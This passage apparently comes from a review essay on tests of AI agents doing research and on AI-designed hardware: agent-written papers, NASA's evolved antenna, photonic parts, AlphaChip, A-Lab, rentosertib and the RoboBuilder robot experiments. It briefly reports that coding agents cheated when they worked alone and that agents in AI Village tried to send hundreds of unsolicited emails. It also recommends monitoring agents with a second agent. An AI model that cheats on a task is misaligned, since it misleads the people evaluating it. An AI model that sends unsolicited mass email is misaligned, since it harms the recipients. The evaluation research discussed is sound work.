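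The graders still gave both papers scores that mean a clear rejection, 2 out of 6 for the one on personality and 1 out of 6 for the one on the alarm. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper claiming that nothing inside such a model could provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that something is impossible.

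The agents could consult an AI reviewer at any time. In 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

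To check whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a more realistic dataset but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the paper.

### How much the rejections show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The logs are more convincing, because the same faults appeared in every run and the researchers could see where each project went wrong.

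The comparison with people is weaker because the original authors had worked on their questions for months, and no human researcher tried to answer either one in six days. The result shows that the agents fell short of publishable research, but not that a person would have done better in the same time. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report, whereas a human researcher could have said so. This rule may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

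The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. They invited collaborators with different expectations and published the full reviews so readers could judge for themselves. The faults the graders describe are so basic that a friendlier reader would probably have rejected the papers too.

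The result may already be out of date. The experiment used Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model. Both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. They also admit that agents could speed up AI development without doing open-ended research, if much of the work consists of improving results on well-defined measures.

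### Objections to open-world evaluations

Most of these experiments were run only once, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues reply that measuring average performance requires large samples, but they want to know the best an agent can do. That reasoning works if the aim is early warning, but it doesn't help a business that needs the job done every day. They accept this, and recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where repeated runs are affordable.

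The real world also changes between tests. An agent that tries to publish an app next year may find the CRUX team's account of how to do it, so a better result wouldn't necessarily mean a better model. A sandbox avoids this problem but leaves out the live services that make the test realistic. Kapoor and colleagues choose realism and accept that results from different years are hard to compare.

Human help can make it unclear who deserves the credit. In a March 2026 experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when they worked alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, and its network could do calculations it had not seen in training. The success belongs to Claude and the researchers together. Kapoor and colleagues still want to allow human help,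 as long as researchers record every intervention.

Developers also often report on their own systems. An Anthropic employee ran the compiler project, and an OpenAI employee reported that Codex had worked alone for 25 hours on a design tool, which no outsider has evaluated. The compiler's code was public, which let other programmers find its faults. Kapoor and colleagues want companies to give outside testers early access to models and legal protection for tests that might break the terms of service.

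Even careful reviewers may miss something important in the logs, because the record of a long job can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Planned tests also cover only what their designers think to look for, and incidents during tests in 2026 revealed abilities that planned measurements had not.

### Six recommendations

When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations, they found that almost every one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a proper account of costs. They make six recommendations, which they call preliminary:

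1. Say which ability the test measures and what a success would imply. This might have prevented much of the argument over the compiler.
2. Let people remove incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do it. Readers can then disagree with a decision such as blaming a crash on the harness rather than the agent.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions and look for things the researchers missed.
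4. Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd. In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Do dry runs first, so that faults in the harness don't spoil the real attempt.
6. Report the cost along with the result, because many agents get further when they have more to spend.

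Kapoor and colleagues also plan to give agents physical tasks, but the app and research experiments took place entirely on computers. Some of this advice would be harder to follow for a physical task, since a dry run could use up materials or break equipment.

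## Objects designed by specialised programs

Engineers were building objects from computer-generated designs long before language models could write apps. A physical artefact is an object that people make and test from an AI system's design. The programs in this section are narrow. One designs bent-wire antennas and another arranges the parts of a computer chip, and neither could do the other's task. Some of their designs were clearly better than the human designs they replaced, but in other cases specialists still disagree about whether the program did well.

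### An antenna that flew in 2006

In March 2006, NASA launched the Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, three small satellites that would study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how one of the mission's antennas was designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by a process modelled on natural selection. They claim that the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

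NASA's engineers set the requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. In every direction between 40° and 80° from straight up, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to send little power back into the radio. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio, V, and the share of power reflected is

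((V − 1)/(V + 1))².

The limit of 1.2 for transmitting therefore allowed less than 1% of the power to come back, and the limit of 1.5 for receiving allowed up to 4%.

The design process was a loop:

1. The program wrote random lists of instructions for building a wire arm. One instruction added a straight piece of wire, and others turned the direction of the next piece.
2. A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate and how much power it would reflect.
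3. The program scored the antennas, kept the better ones and varied their instructions to make a new generation. It then went back to the simulator.
4. After many runs, the engineers picked the best antenna, built it and measured it.

The score was the product of three numbers, which measured reflected power, how far the signal fell short of its target, and how many directions were below the minimum. Lower scores were better. The engineers had tuned these numbers by hand. For example, bringing V under the limit improved the score a lot, reducing it further improved the score less, and going below 1.1 brought no improvement, so the program didn't keep optimising a value that was already good enough.

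While the first antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to cover the area directly above it. The first design had four identical arms, and their symmetry left a dead spot there. The engineers changed the program to design a single arm, and they ruled out branches because those had been difficult to make precisely. Because the satellites spun about 40 times a minute, the engineers also rewarded designs whose signal was even all the way round. They had a new antenna, shaped like a bent paper clip, within a month.

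NASA originally hired a contractor, who designed a conventional antenna made of four spiralling wires. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the engineers tested pairs on a mock-up.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| two conventional | 38% |
| one conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| two evolved | 93% |

That is a large improvement, and the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. The evolved design was only one of the antennas on the mission, so 80% is probably closer to what flew than 93%. The human baseline is a single contractor's antenna, and another firm might have done better.

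The same method worked again on an antenna for a NASA communications satellite. The specification called for two kinds of antenna element, one that only received and one that also transmitted, and the program found a single design that could serve as both. Its performance in the laboratory matched the simulation well. Antennas suit this approach because their physics is well understood and a fast computer can simulate many candidates.

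### Starting from the wanted behaviour

Engineers usually pick a shape, calculate what it will do and adjust it. In inverse design, they specify the behaviour they want and a program searches for a shape that produces it. An early example is the ST5 antenna, which was designed by an evolutionary search. This method is slow because it changes designs more or less at random. A program that can calculate which small changes would help can reach a good design in far fewer steps.

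Suppose the object is a flat piece of material that has to steer light. The program divides the area into pixels and gives each one a number p, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. It then simulates the light and calculates the error,

E = Σ (wanted output − simulated output)²,

where the sum runs over all the colours and exits that matter. Each pixel then changes in whichever direction lowers the error:

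new p = old p − η × (slope of E with respect to p),

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this until the error stops falling, while pushing every pixel towards fully solid or fully empty.

Calculating the slopes takes the most computation. An area of 8 by 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) with pixels of 40 nanometres has 40,000 pixels. If the program changed one pixel at a time to measure its effect, each step would take 40,000 extra simulations. A mathematical shortcut called the adjoint method calculates all 40,000 slopes from two simulations. One sends light forwards through the device, and the other sends the error backwards from the exit.

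Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* describes three parts for photonic chips, all created by inverse design. Photonic chips carry information as light instead of electric current. One part splits light by colour, one sorts it by the shape of its wave, and one is a mirror. All three are made of silicon nitride, which loses little light. Engineers had previously designed silicon nitride parts by hand. A team from Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light published the work in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

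A shape that works in a simulator may have details too fine to manufacture. The team therefore set a minimum size for every feature and had the program look for designs that would still work despite small manufacturing errors. Kiyoul Yang, who co-led the work, says inverse design becomes practical only when these limits are part of the search.

The researchers made the parts and measured them. According to Optics and Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components*, the colour splitters took up 50 to 300 times less area than conventional ones, and the sorters about 500 times less. Harvard's figure of 500 for all three is therefore too high for the splitters. The mirrors measured 11 by 2.8 micrometres and reflected up to 98.5% of the light, a rate at which about half would remain after 46 reflections.

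A second measurement roughly confirms that figure. Two facing mirrors trap light between them, and physicists call the quality of the trap its finesse. For two identical mirrors that reflect a share R of the light, with no other losses, it is

finesse = π√R/(1 − R).

With R = 0.985, the finesse comes to about 208. The team measured a finesse of more than 160, which corresponds to mirrors that reflect about 98.1% of the light. Losses between the mirrors could explain the small difference.

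These parts are smaller than conventional ones, which matters a lot to designers who want hundreds of them on one chip. A designer with plenty of space might still choose a larger part if it lost less light.

This method doesn't require a neural network or training data. Whether it counts as AI depends on the definition. It does under Minsky's, because a person would need intelligence to design such a part, but the program is a simulator with a good method for following a gradient.

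### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses neural networks to help design radio chips. Every phone and car radar has chips that send and receive radio signals, and the chips' performance depends largely on the metal patterns that carry signals between the transistors. People still draw these patterns largely from experience. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta's 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, in which he compares one AI-designed amplifier to a QR code. He reports that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

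Simulating one metal pattern accurately is slow, so Sengupta's group trained a neural network to imitate the simulator. According to AInauten's *KI entwirft Funkchips, auf die menschliche Ingenieure kaum gekommen wären* (2026), a machine-written summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* article, each prediction takes milliseconds. In work published in 2024, a search for a structure with several inputs and outputs took minutes instead of days or weeks. AInauten's *AI is designing radio chips that humans couldn't even imagine* (2026) adds that the QR-code amplifier dates from 2023 and covers 30 to 100 gigahertz, reportedly with record bandwidth, output power and efficiency.

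Using a neural network to imitate the simulator adds a risk, because the search favours designs that the network overrates. If 10,000 designs are equally good and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the winner will look almost 4% better than it is. Designers can catch this by running the full simulation on the finalists, and measuring the finished chip shows how well it performs. The people who designed these chips also measured them and reported the records, so an independent test would be useful.

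The approach is still improving. The Princeton designs used a single layer of metal, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), whereas a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has written algorithms that use several layers. The university says this is a large part of why his chips perform better and take up less space, which he prices at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. The university is promoting its own researcher, but a leading chip conference gave him two places on its 2026 programme. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a project of nearly $10 million, led by Sengupta and supported by government and industry, to automate this kind of design.

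### Physics experiments

Programs have also designed whole experiments. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a review published in *Nature* in September, describes a move from tuning a few settings to proposing new layouts. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* gives an example of each. In the first, AI adjusts the controls of an experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, while it runs. In the second, a program gets a set of lenses, lasers, mirrors and detectors and works out how to arrange them.

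An experiment may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so physicists can't build every design that looks good in simulation. They haven't built the most impressive one, a layout for LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves by measuring changes in length far smaller than a proton. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI-designed layout could have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive if physicists had known of it during construction. The number of detectable sources grows roughly with the cube of a detector's range, so a 10 to 15% gain in range would mean 33 to 52% more sources. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum physicist at the University of Toronto, points out that thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years and missed the idea. Their work is an excellent human baseline, but the improvement from the AI's design has only been calculated.

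Physicists have built smaller experiments that grew out of this work. Mario Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN that designs experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. In a talk, Krenn listed papers based on its ideas, including one from 2023 in which an undetected photon controls how other photons interfere.

Sometimes it takes a person to recognise what such a program has found. Scientific American reports that Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals that each produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He expected combined states of at most nine dimensions, but one solution had many more. He eventually worked out that MELVIN was using a technique that physicists had developed in the early 1990s. Krenn and his colleagues then turned it into a general method, which they published in 2017.

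### AlphaChip: in use, but is it better?

Google's AlphaChip positions the large blocks of a computer chip, which are mostly memory. Bad placement makes the wires between them long and crowded, which slows the chip and wastes power. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers claimed that their method could produce a floorplan in under six hours that matched or beat human designers' work on all the key measures.

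AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a reward. It places the blocks one at a time and gets its reward at the end:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density),

where λ and γ are weights that the engineers set. This is a quick estimate of quality. The true speed and power of the chip become clear only after other software has added millions of smaller parts and all the wiring.

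An obvious alternative is simulated annealing, an old and simple method. The program moves blocks at random and keeps any move that lowers the layout's penalty score. To avoid getting stuck in a mediocre layout, it also keeps a move that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The program gradually lowers T, which makes it less likely to keep such moves. For example, it keeps a move that raises the score by 2 about 14% of the time when T is 1, but only about 2% of the time when T is 0.5.

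The *Nature* paper left out data and steps that others needed to repeat the work. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to fill the gaps and tested the method against several alternatives. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with those of another evaluation and concluded that Google's method was slower and gave worse results than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. A 2022 study inside Google had also claimed that simulated annealing, properly implemented, gave better results.

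Google's researchers say that the critics never ran their method. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object that Cheng and colleagues skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips first. They also say that the replication used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on chips unlike modern ones. The lack of pre-training seems the most serious objection, since learning from earlier chips is supposed to be the method's main advantage over simulated annealing.

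Both sides have something to gain. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* notes that Markov works at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. It also reports that *Nature* investigated the paper and that an outside expert withdrew his favourable commentary for the journal. The investigation ended in 2024 without a retraction, and the paper's authors published an addendum. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a pre-trained version of the program at the same time. This release answers part of the complaint about missing material.

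AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to use. Goldie and colleagues report that Google has put them in three more generations of its AI chips and in a processor for its data centres, and that it has used AlphaChip for a larger share of the blocks in each generation of AI chips than in the last. A company is unlikely to keep using layouts that don't work.

It isn't settled whether these layouts are "superhuman", as Google calls them. Google reports a growing lead over its own experts, but outsiders can't see those comparisons, and nobody manufactures the same chip with both layouts to compare them. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for results on public benchmarks and didn't get them. It quotes Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, as saying that researchers haven't been able to verify the claims but can't say they are wrong either. An independent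 group could probably settle most of the question by testing every method on the same public, modern chips with the same computing budget, then finishing each layout and comparing speed and power.

### A-Lab: what did the robots make?

The argument over A-Lab was about what it had made. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Researchers there and at Google DeepMind used databases of simulated materials to pick compounds that should be stable. Software trained on published recipes then proposed ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine examined the product, and other software analysed the results to identify it. If a recipe failed, the system tried to find a better one.

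*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds. It ran for 17 days and did 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

The problem was interpreting the X-ray patterns. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers that scatter X-rays at particular angles, and the resulting pattern helps identify the crystal. Suppose a predicted crystal has two metals in separate, fixed positions. A disordered version, with the two metals mixed at random over those same positions, can produce an almost identical pattern, and chemists may have known that version for decades.

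Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and found that this had probably happened in two-thirds of the claimed successes. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, defended the results but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better.

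In *Author Correction*, since published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "new" to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. If the removed compound no longer counts as an attempt, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The paper's title now reads "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

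The corrected result is still useful, because a machine that follows up computer predictions day and night, and gets most of them right, could save chemists a lot of work. But the public had heard that AI had discovered 41 new materials, and that claim did not hold up. The compound in the training data shows that contamination can affect a physical experiment, even though the robots really made the powder.

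### Rentosertib, a drug still on trial

Drugs take much longer to judge than antennas. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and approved drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how one of the company's programs ranked possible biological targets and proposed a protein called TNIK, and how another generated and refined a molecule to block it. Biologists already knew of TNIK, but the physician leading the current trial says that nobody had linked it to fibrosis before.

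BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* reports on the phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. The trial enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

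| Group | Average change in 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |

The intervals come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml, but with only about 18 people in each, a rough calculation gives a confidence interval of about −10 to 250 ml, so the result could be due to chance. The comparison also involves some selection, because it uses the best of three schedules. However, lung capacity tended to do better at higher doses, as we'd expect if the drug works.

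Most measures of quality of life were inconclusive. Drug Discovery and Development reports that serious side effects from the treatment were rare and about equally common in every group, and that the side effects that led patients to stop taking the drug were mostly liver problems or diarrhoea.

Insilico Medicine (2026) gave rentosertib to the first phase 3 patient in September. This trial is much larger and longer, with a target of 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the trial has 47 sites, all in China, and will compare how fast patients lose lung capacity each year on the drug and on the placebo. The lead physician expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. When the phase 2a results came out in 2025, *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the drug's developers, stated that no drug from AI-powered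 discovery had yet made it through clinical testing, and rentosertib still hasn't.

### Who did which part

All of these programs worked inside a frame that people had built, though people's share of the work varied.

| Object | Who set the goal | What judged candidates during the search | Who made the final choice | Who made it | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | NASA | antenna simulator, with a score the engineers wrote | engineers | project team | engineers, in a NASA test chamber |
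| Photonic parts | Harvard and Max Planck researchers | physics simulator | researchers | researchers, partly in a Harvard facility | researchers |
| Radio chips | Princeton researchers | neural network trained to imitate a simulator | researchers | chip foundry | researchers |
| LIGO layout | physicists | physics simulator | physicists | nobody yet | nobody yet |
| AlphaChip layouts | Google's engineers | quick cost formula | Google's engineers | chip manufacturers | Google |
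| A-Lab powders | Berkeley and Google DeepMind researchers | simulated stability and software that proposed recipes | software, within the researchers' list | robots | X-ray machine and software, later people |
| Rentosertib | Insilico | Insilico's prediction software | Insilico's scientists | chemists | hospital doctors, in Insilico's trial |

The people who wrote the simulators and scores contributed more than the table shows. When NASA changed the orbit, the evolutionary algorithm could have run for years without finding a good antenna, because its instructions always produced four identical arms, which always left a dead spot overhead. An engineer had to notice this and change the instructions.

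Of these projects, A-Lab involved the fewest people, and it is the only one in which software was the first to interpret the measurements. Its worst mistakes were in those interpretations. The robots mixed and heated the powders correctly, but nobody with Leeman's experience looked closely at the X-ray patterns before the paper was published.

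## Machines designed by general-purpose agents

Each program in the last section could design only one kind of object. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-6 can choose what sort of machine a job needs, pick the parts and write the control program, which is much closer to what an engineer does.

The fullest test of this ability so far is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT. AI agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, and the researchers built the ones that succeeded in simulation and ran them on real obstacle courses. The agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots, and the researchers built 135 robots by hand.

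### A box of parts and ten obstacles

The agents design with a real stock of 3,057 pieces that fit standard toy bricks. The pieces come in 132 types, including beams, gears, wheels, chains and motors. Before a simulation starts, software checks that the design uses only pieces from this stock, that none of them overlap and that the gears mesh.

The ten obstacles are a ramp, a wall, a set of steps, a gap, a gap with a drop on the far side, a narrow bridge, a hanging cord, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each has three levels of difficulty, which makes 30 tasks. An agent gets 30 simulations per task. To pass, its robot must reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds, from each of three slightly different starts. If the agent fails, it gets 30 more simulations and may add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part that it designs.

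An agent can try only a tiny fraction of the possible robots. Suppose each new piece can be any of 132 types, in any of 10 free places and 4 orientations. The number of robots with 25 pieces is then roughly

(132 × 10 × 4)²⁵/25! ≈ 10⁶⁸,

where dividing by 25! allows for the fact that the order of assembly doesn't matter. The median robot that passed had 114 pieces.

The control is open-loop, which means that each robot follows a timed list of motor commands that the agent wrote in advance. The robots have no sensors and nobody steers them, so they can't correct their course if a wheel slips.

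The four agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex. They had no web access, and each did every task once.

### Fifteen robots that failed

The sim-to-real gap is the probability that a design fails in reality, given that it passed in simulation:

gap = P(fails on the real course | passes in the simulator).

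At first, the designs did far worse in reality than in simulation. The original simulator used public data about the parts, with estimates where there was no data. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but when the researchers built them all, none crossed its real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh.

Fifteen designs is still a small sample. If a share p of such designs really worked, the chance that 15 in a row would fail is (1 − p)¹⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. At 95% confidence, then, up to 18% of designs that passed in the original simulator could have worked. (The 44 tries can't be used in this sum, because a badly designed robot will tend to fail every time.)

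Opus 5.5 then had to correct the simulator. It asked the researchers for simple measurements, such as the angle at which a brick starts to slide down a tilted board. The tangent of that angle is the coefficient of friction, so a brick that slid at 23° had a coefficient of 0.42. In another measurement, a friction pin, which holds two beams at an angle, gave way at less than a fifth of the turning force originally estimated.

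Opus 5.5 also compared videos of the real robots with their simulations. It added effects that the simulator had left out, such as joints that peel apart slowly, chains that skip teeth and batteries that weaken under load. It kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the runs used for fitting and remained accurate on runs set aside for checking. The corrected simulator predicted the outcome of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 set aside.

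### How many simulated passes held

The main test used the corrected simulator and new designs. With four agents, there were 40 tasks at each level.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held | Crossed after one redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 | 77% | 37 |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 | 68% | 25 |
| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 | 42% | no redesigns |

Overall, 57 of 86 passes in simulation (66%) held up in reality, a sim-to-real gap of 34%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. The early and later designs differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the new simulator's effect exactly, but a rise from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is far too large to be due to chance.

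At level 3, only 8 of the 40 attempts (20%) ended with a robot that crossed the obstacle, and the rest failed either in simulation or in reality. The real-world test was fairly lenient, because a robot had up to three tries and needed only one success. At levels 1 and 2, 68% of individual tries succeeded.

A simulator that was right about 92% of the filmed runs can still be wrong about a third of the designs it passes, because bad designs can far outnumber good ones. Suppose only 10% of the designs an agent tries would work, and the simulator judges 92% of both good and bad designs correctly. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes 92 of the 100 good ones and 72 of the 900 bad ones, so 44% of its passes are wrong. The 92% also overstates the simulator's accuracy, since Opus 5.5 had fitted the simulator to most of those runs. And agents keep changing a design until the simulator passes it, which favours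 designs that benefit from its errors, as in the search for radio chips.

The agents used about 70% of their simulations for a different task, making the robots lighter or faster. They did this well in simulation, where the median lightened robot had between 52% and 70% of its original mass, depending on the agent. However, nobody built these versions, and a robot with no spare mass probably has less margin for the simulator's errors.

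### Learning from a filmed failure

At levels 1 and 2, each robot that failed on the real course went back to the agent that had designed it:

1. The agent watches the videos of the failure next to the simulation, and records where the two diverge and which part is responsible.
2. It may make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. Software accepts the change only if the failed robot now fails in simulation too.
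3. It designs a new robot, which has to pass the usual test and at least three of five simulations with altered conditions, such as weaker motors.
4. The researchers build the new robot and run it.

For example, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels for the level-2 bumps. It crossed in simulation, but in reality its wheels spun against a ridge. After watching the video, Opus 5.5 lowered the friction between hard plastic and the bumps in the simulation from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then failed too. Opus 5.5's next robot crossed the bumps using wheel-legs, which are rotating spokes that step over things, driven by a slow, strong worm gear.

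Of 18 such failures, 13 became successes, which raised the share of passes that held at levels 1 and 2 from 73% to 93%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from watching the videos, because no agent redesigned a failed robot without them. Of the 17 redesigns that the researchers built for these failures, 76% crossed, close to the 73% for first designs. A second robot designed without the video might have done about as well, particularly if it also had to pass the extra simulations. But the failures probably included the harder tasks, where a second attempt without the video would be less likely to work. The redesigns do suggest that the agents used what they saw. When a robot had got partway across, they usually replaced its mechanism, and all seven of those redesigns succeeded.

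The order of the agents also changed once the robots were real.

| Agent | Passed in simulation, of 30 | Crossed for real | Crossed after one redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

Opus 5.5 did best in the simulator, but Astra's robots crossed the most real obstacles. Each agent did each task only once and the top three are close, so neither ranking is reliable.

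### One robot for every obstacle

In the last task, each agent had 300 simulations to design one robot for all ten level-1 obstacles. It could write a separate motor program for each obstacle, but the hardware had to stay the same. The agents designed the whole structure as printed parts and took only mechanical and electrical components from the box.

Every agent had passed at least nine of these obstacles with separate robots, but their single robots crossed between two and six of the ten real courses. The obstacles place conflicting demands on a robot, which needs high clearance for the bumps, a narrow track for the bridge, a long reach for the wall and a low weight to hang from the cord. None of the four robots combined all of these. Two of them crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, so simulated results could be too low as well as too high.

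Splitting up the work helped somewhat. In one set-up, ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle, and another agent combined their ideas into a single robot. With this approach, three of the four models reached seven obstacles in simulation. That was the best of several set-ups, each run only once. Nobody built the resulting robots.

Another set-up made agents write measurable requirements first, such as clearance and reach, and then checked each design against them. Opus 5.5 produced 88 designs that met all its own requirements, but 67 of them failed in simulation, so the requirements evidently left out much of what makes a robot work.

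### Better than random search, but no human comparison

Nehme and colleagues compared the agents with two automatic methods: random search, which tries random designs, and a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one that produced NASA's antenna. Both methods had the same parts and the same number of simulations as the agents. Neither passed any task, while the agents passed 86 of 120. With ten times as many simulations, the two methods succeeded in 3 of 20 runs at level 1.

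This shows that the agents need far fewer trials, but the comparison favored them. The genetic algorithm kept six designs at a time, so it completed only about five generations in 30 simulations. Its designs all rolled on wheels or treads, which are little use for hanging from a cord. Nehme and colleagues say that these are not the strongest possible searches. A search might do much better if specialists adapted it to these obstacles, as NASA's engineers adapted theirs to antennas.

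The agents' advantage comes from testing and revising their designs as well as from knowledge of engineering. No model passed more than 2 of the 30 tasks when it had to submit a design in one go, without the simulator or the checking software. Even the strongest agent needed a median of 8.5 simulations to pass.

The experiments and appendices include no human design team, so the results can't show how the agents compare with engineers. A teenager with the same bricks might build machines that cross all the level-1 obstacles in an afternoon, or most engineers might fail at the level-3 cord. Testing a few teams of engineering students with the same parts, rules and simulator would provide a useful baseline.

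The claim that agents "invent" mechanisms has a similar weakness, because Nehme and colleagues measured novelty by how much the agents' designs differed from those of the automatic searches, not from existing machines. Some of the robots are clever, but one of these hangs from the cord like a cable car, an idea engineers have long known.

### What people still did

People assembled all 135 robots from about 13,000 pieces. The researchers estimated that the work took 240 hours, based on 43 seconds per piece plus half an hour for each robot on each course. They also chose the stock of parts, built the courses, wrote the rules and reference documents, repaired robots that broke in earlier tries and judged the results from the videos. The agents chose the type of machine, its layout and its program. They picked motors and battery boxes from the stock but didn't design any electronics.

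Assembly by hand is slow, and nothing in the tasks encouraged the agents to make it easier. The median robot that passed a task had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing robot with the fewest, and a quarter of all the pieces served only to join others.

Other projects use robots for simple assembly. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2025) describes a system from MIT and elsewhere that designs simple furniture from a spoken or written request and has a robot arm assemble it. Carnegie Mellon University has a system that turns a written idea into a design, checks that the structure is sound and has robots build it. If robots could also build and test machines like those in RoboBuilder, an agent could repeat the cycle of failure and redesign many more times. These robots would need finer skills than stacking blocks or panels, since an agent's typical design includes gears, chains and axles and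 takes about 80 minutes to assemble by hand.

### Three soft robots out of 210 designs

RoboBuilder's 66% is a useful measure of the sim-to-real gap because the researchers built every design that passed one of the 30 tasks, including the bad ones. Building just the best designs would have shown only that success is possible.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the selective approach in *Bridging Language and Physics*. They had GPT-5 design continuum robots, which are flexible arms and bodies that bend when motors pull on cables inside them. GPT-5 produced 15 designs for each of 14 tasks, which included pushing a button, catching a moving object, crawling through a tunnel and opening drawers.

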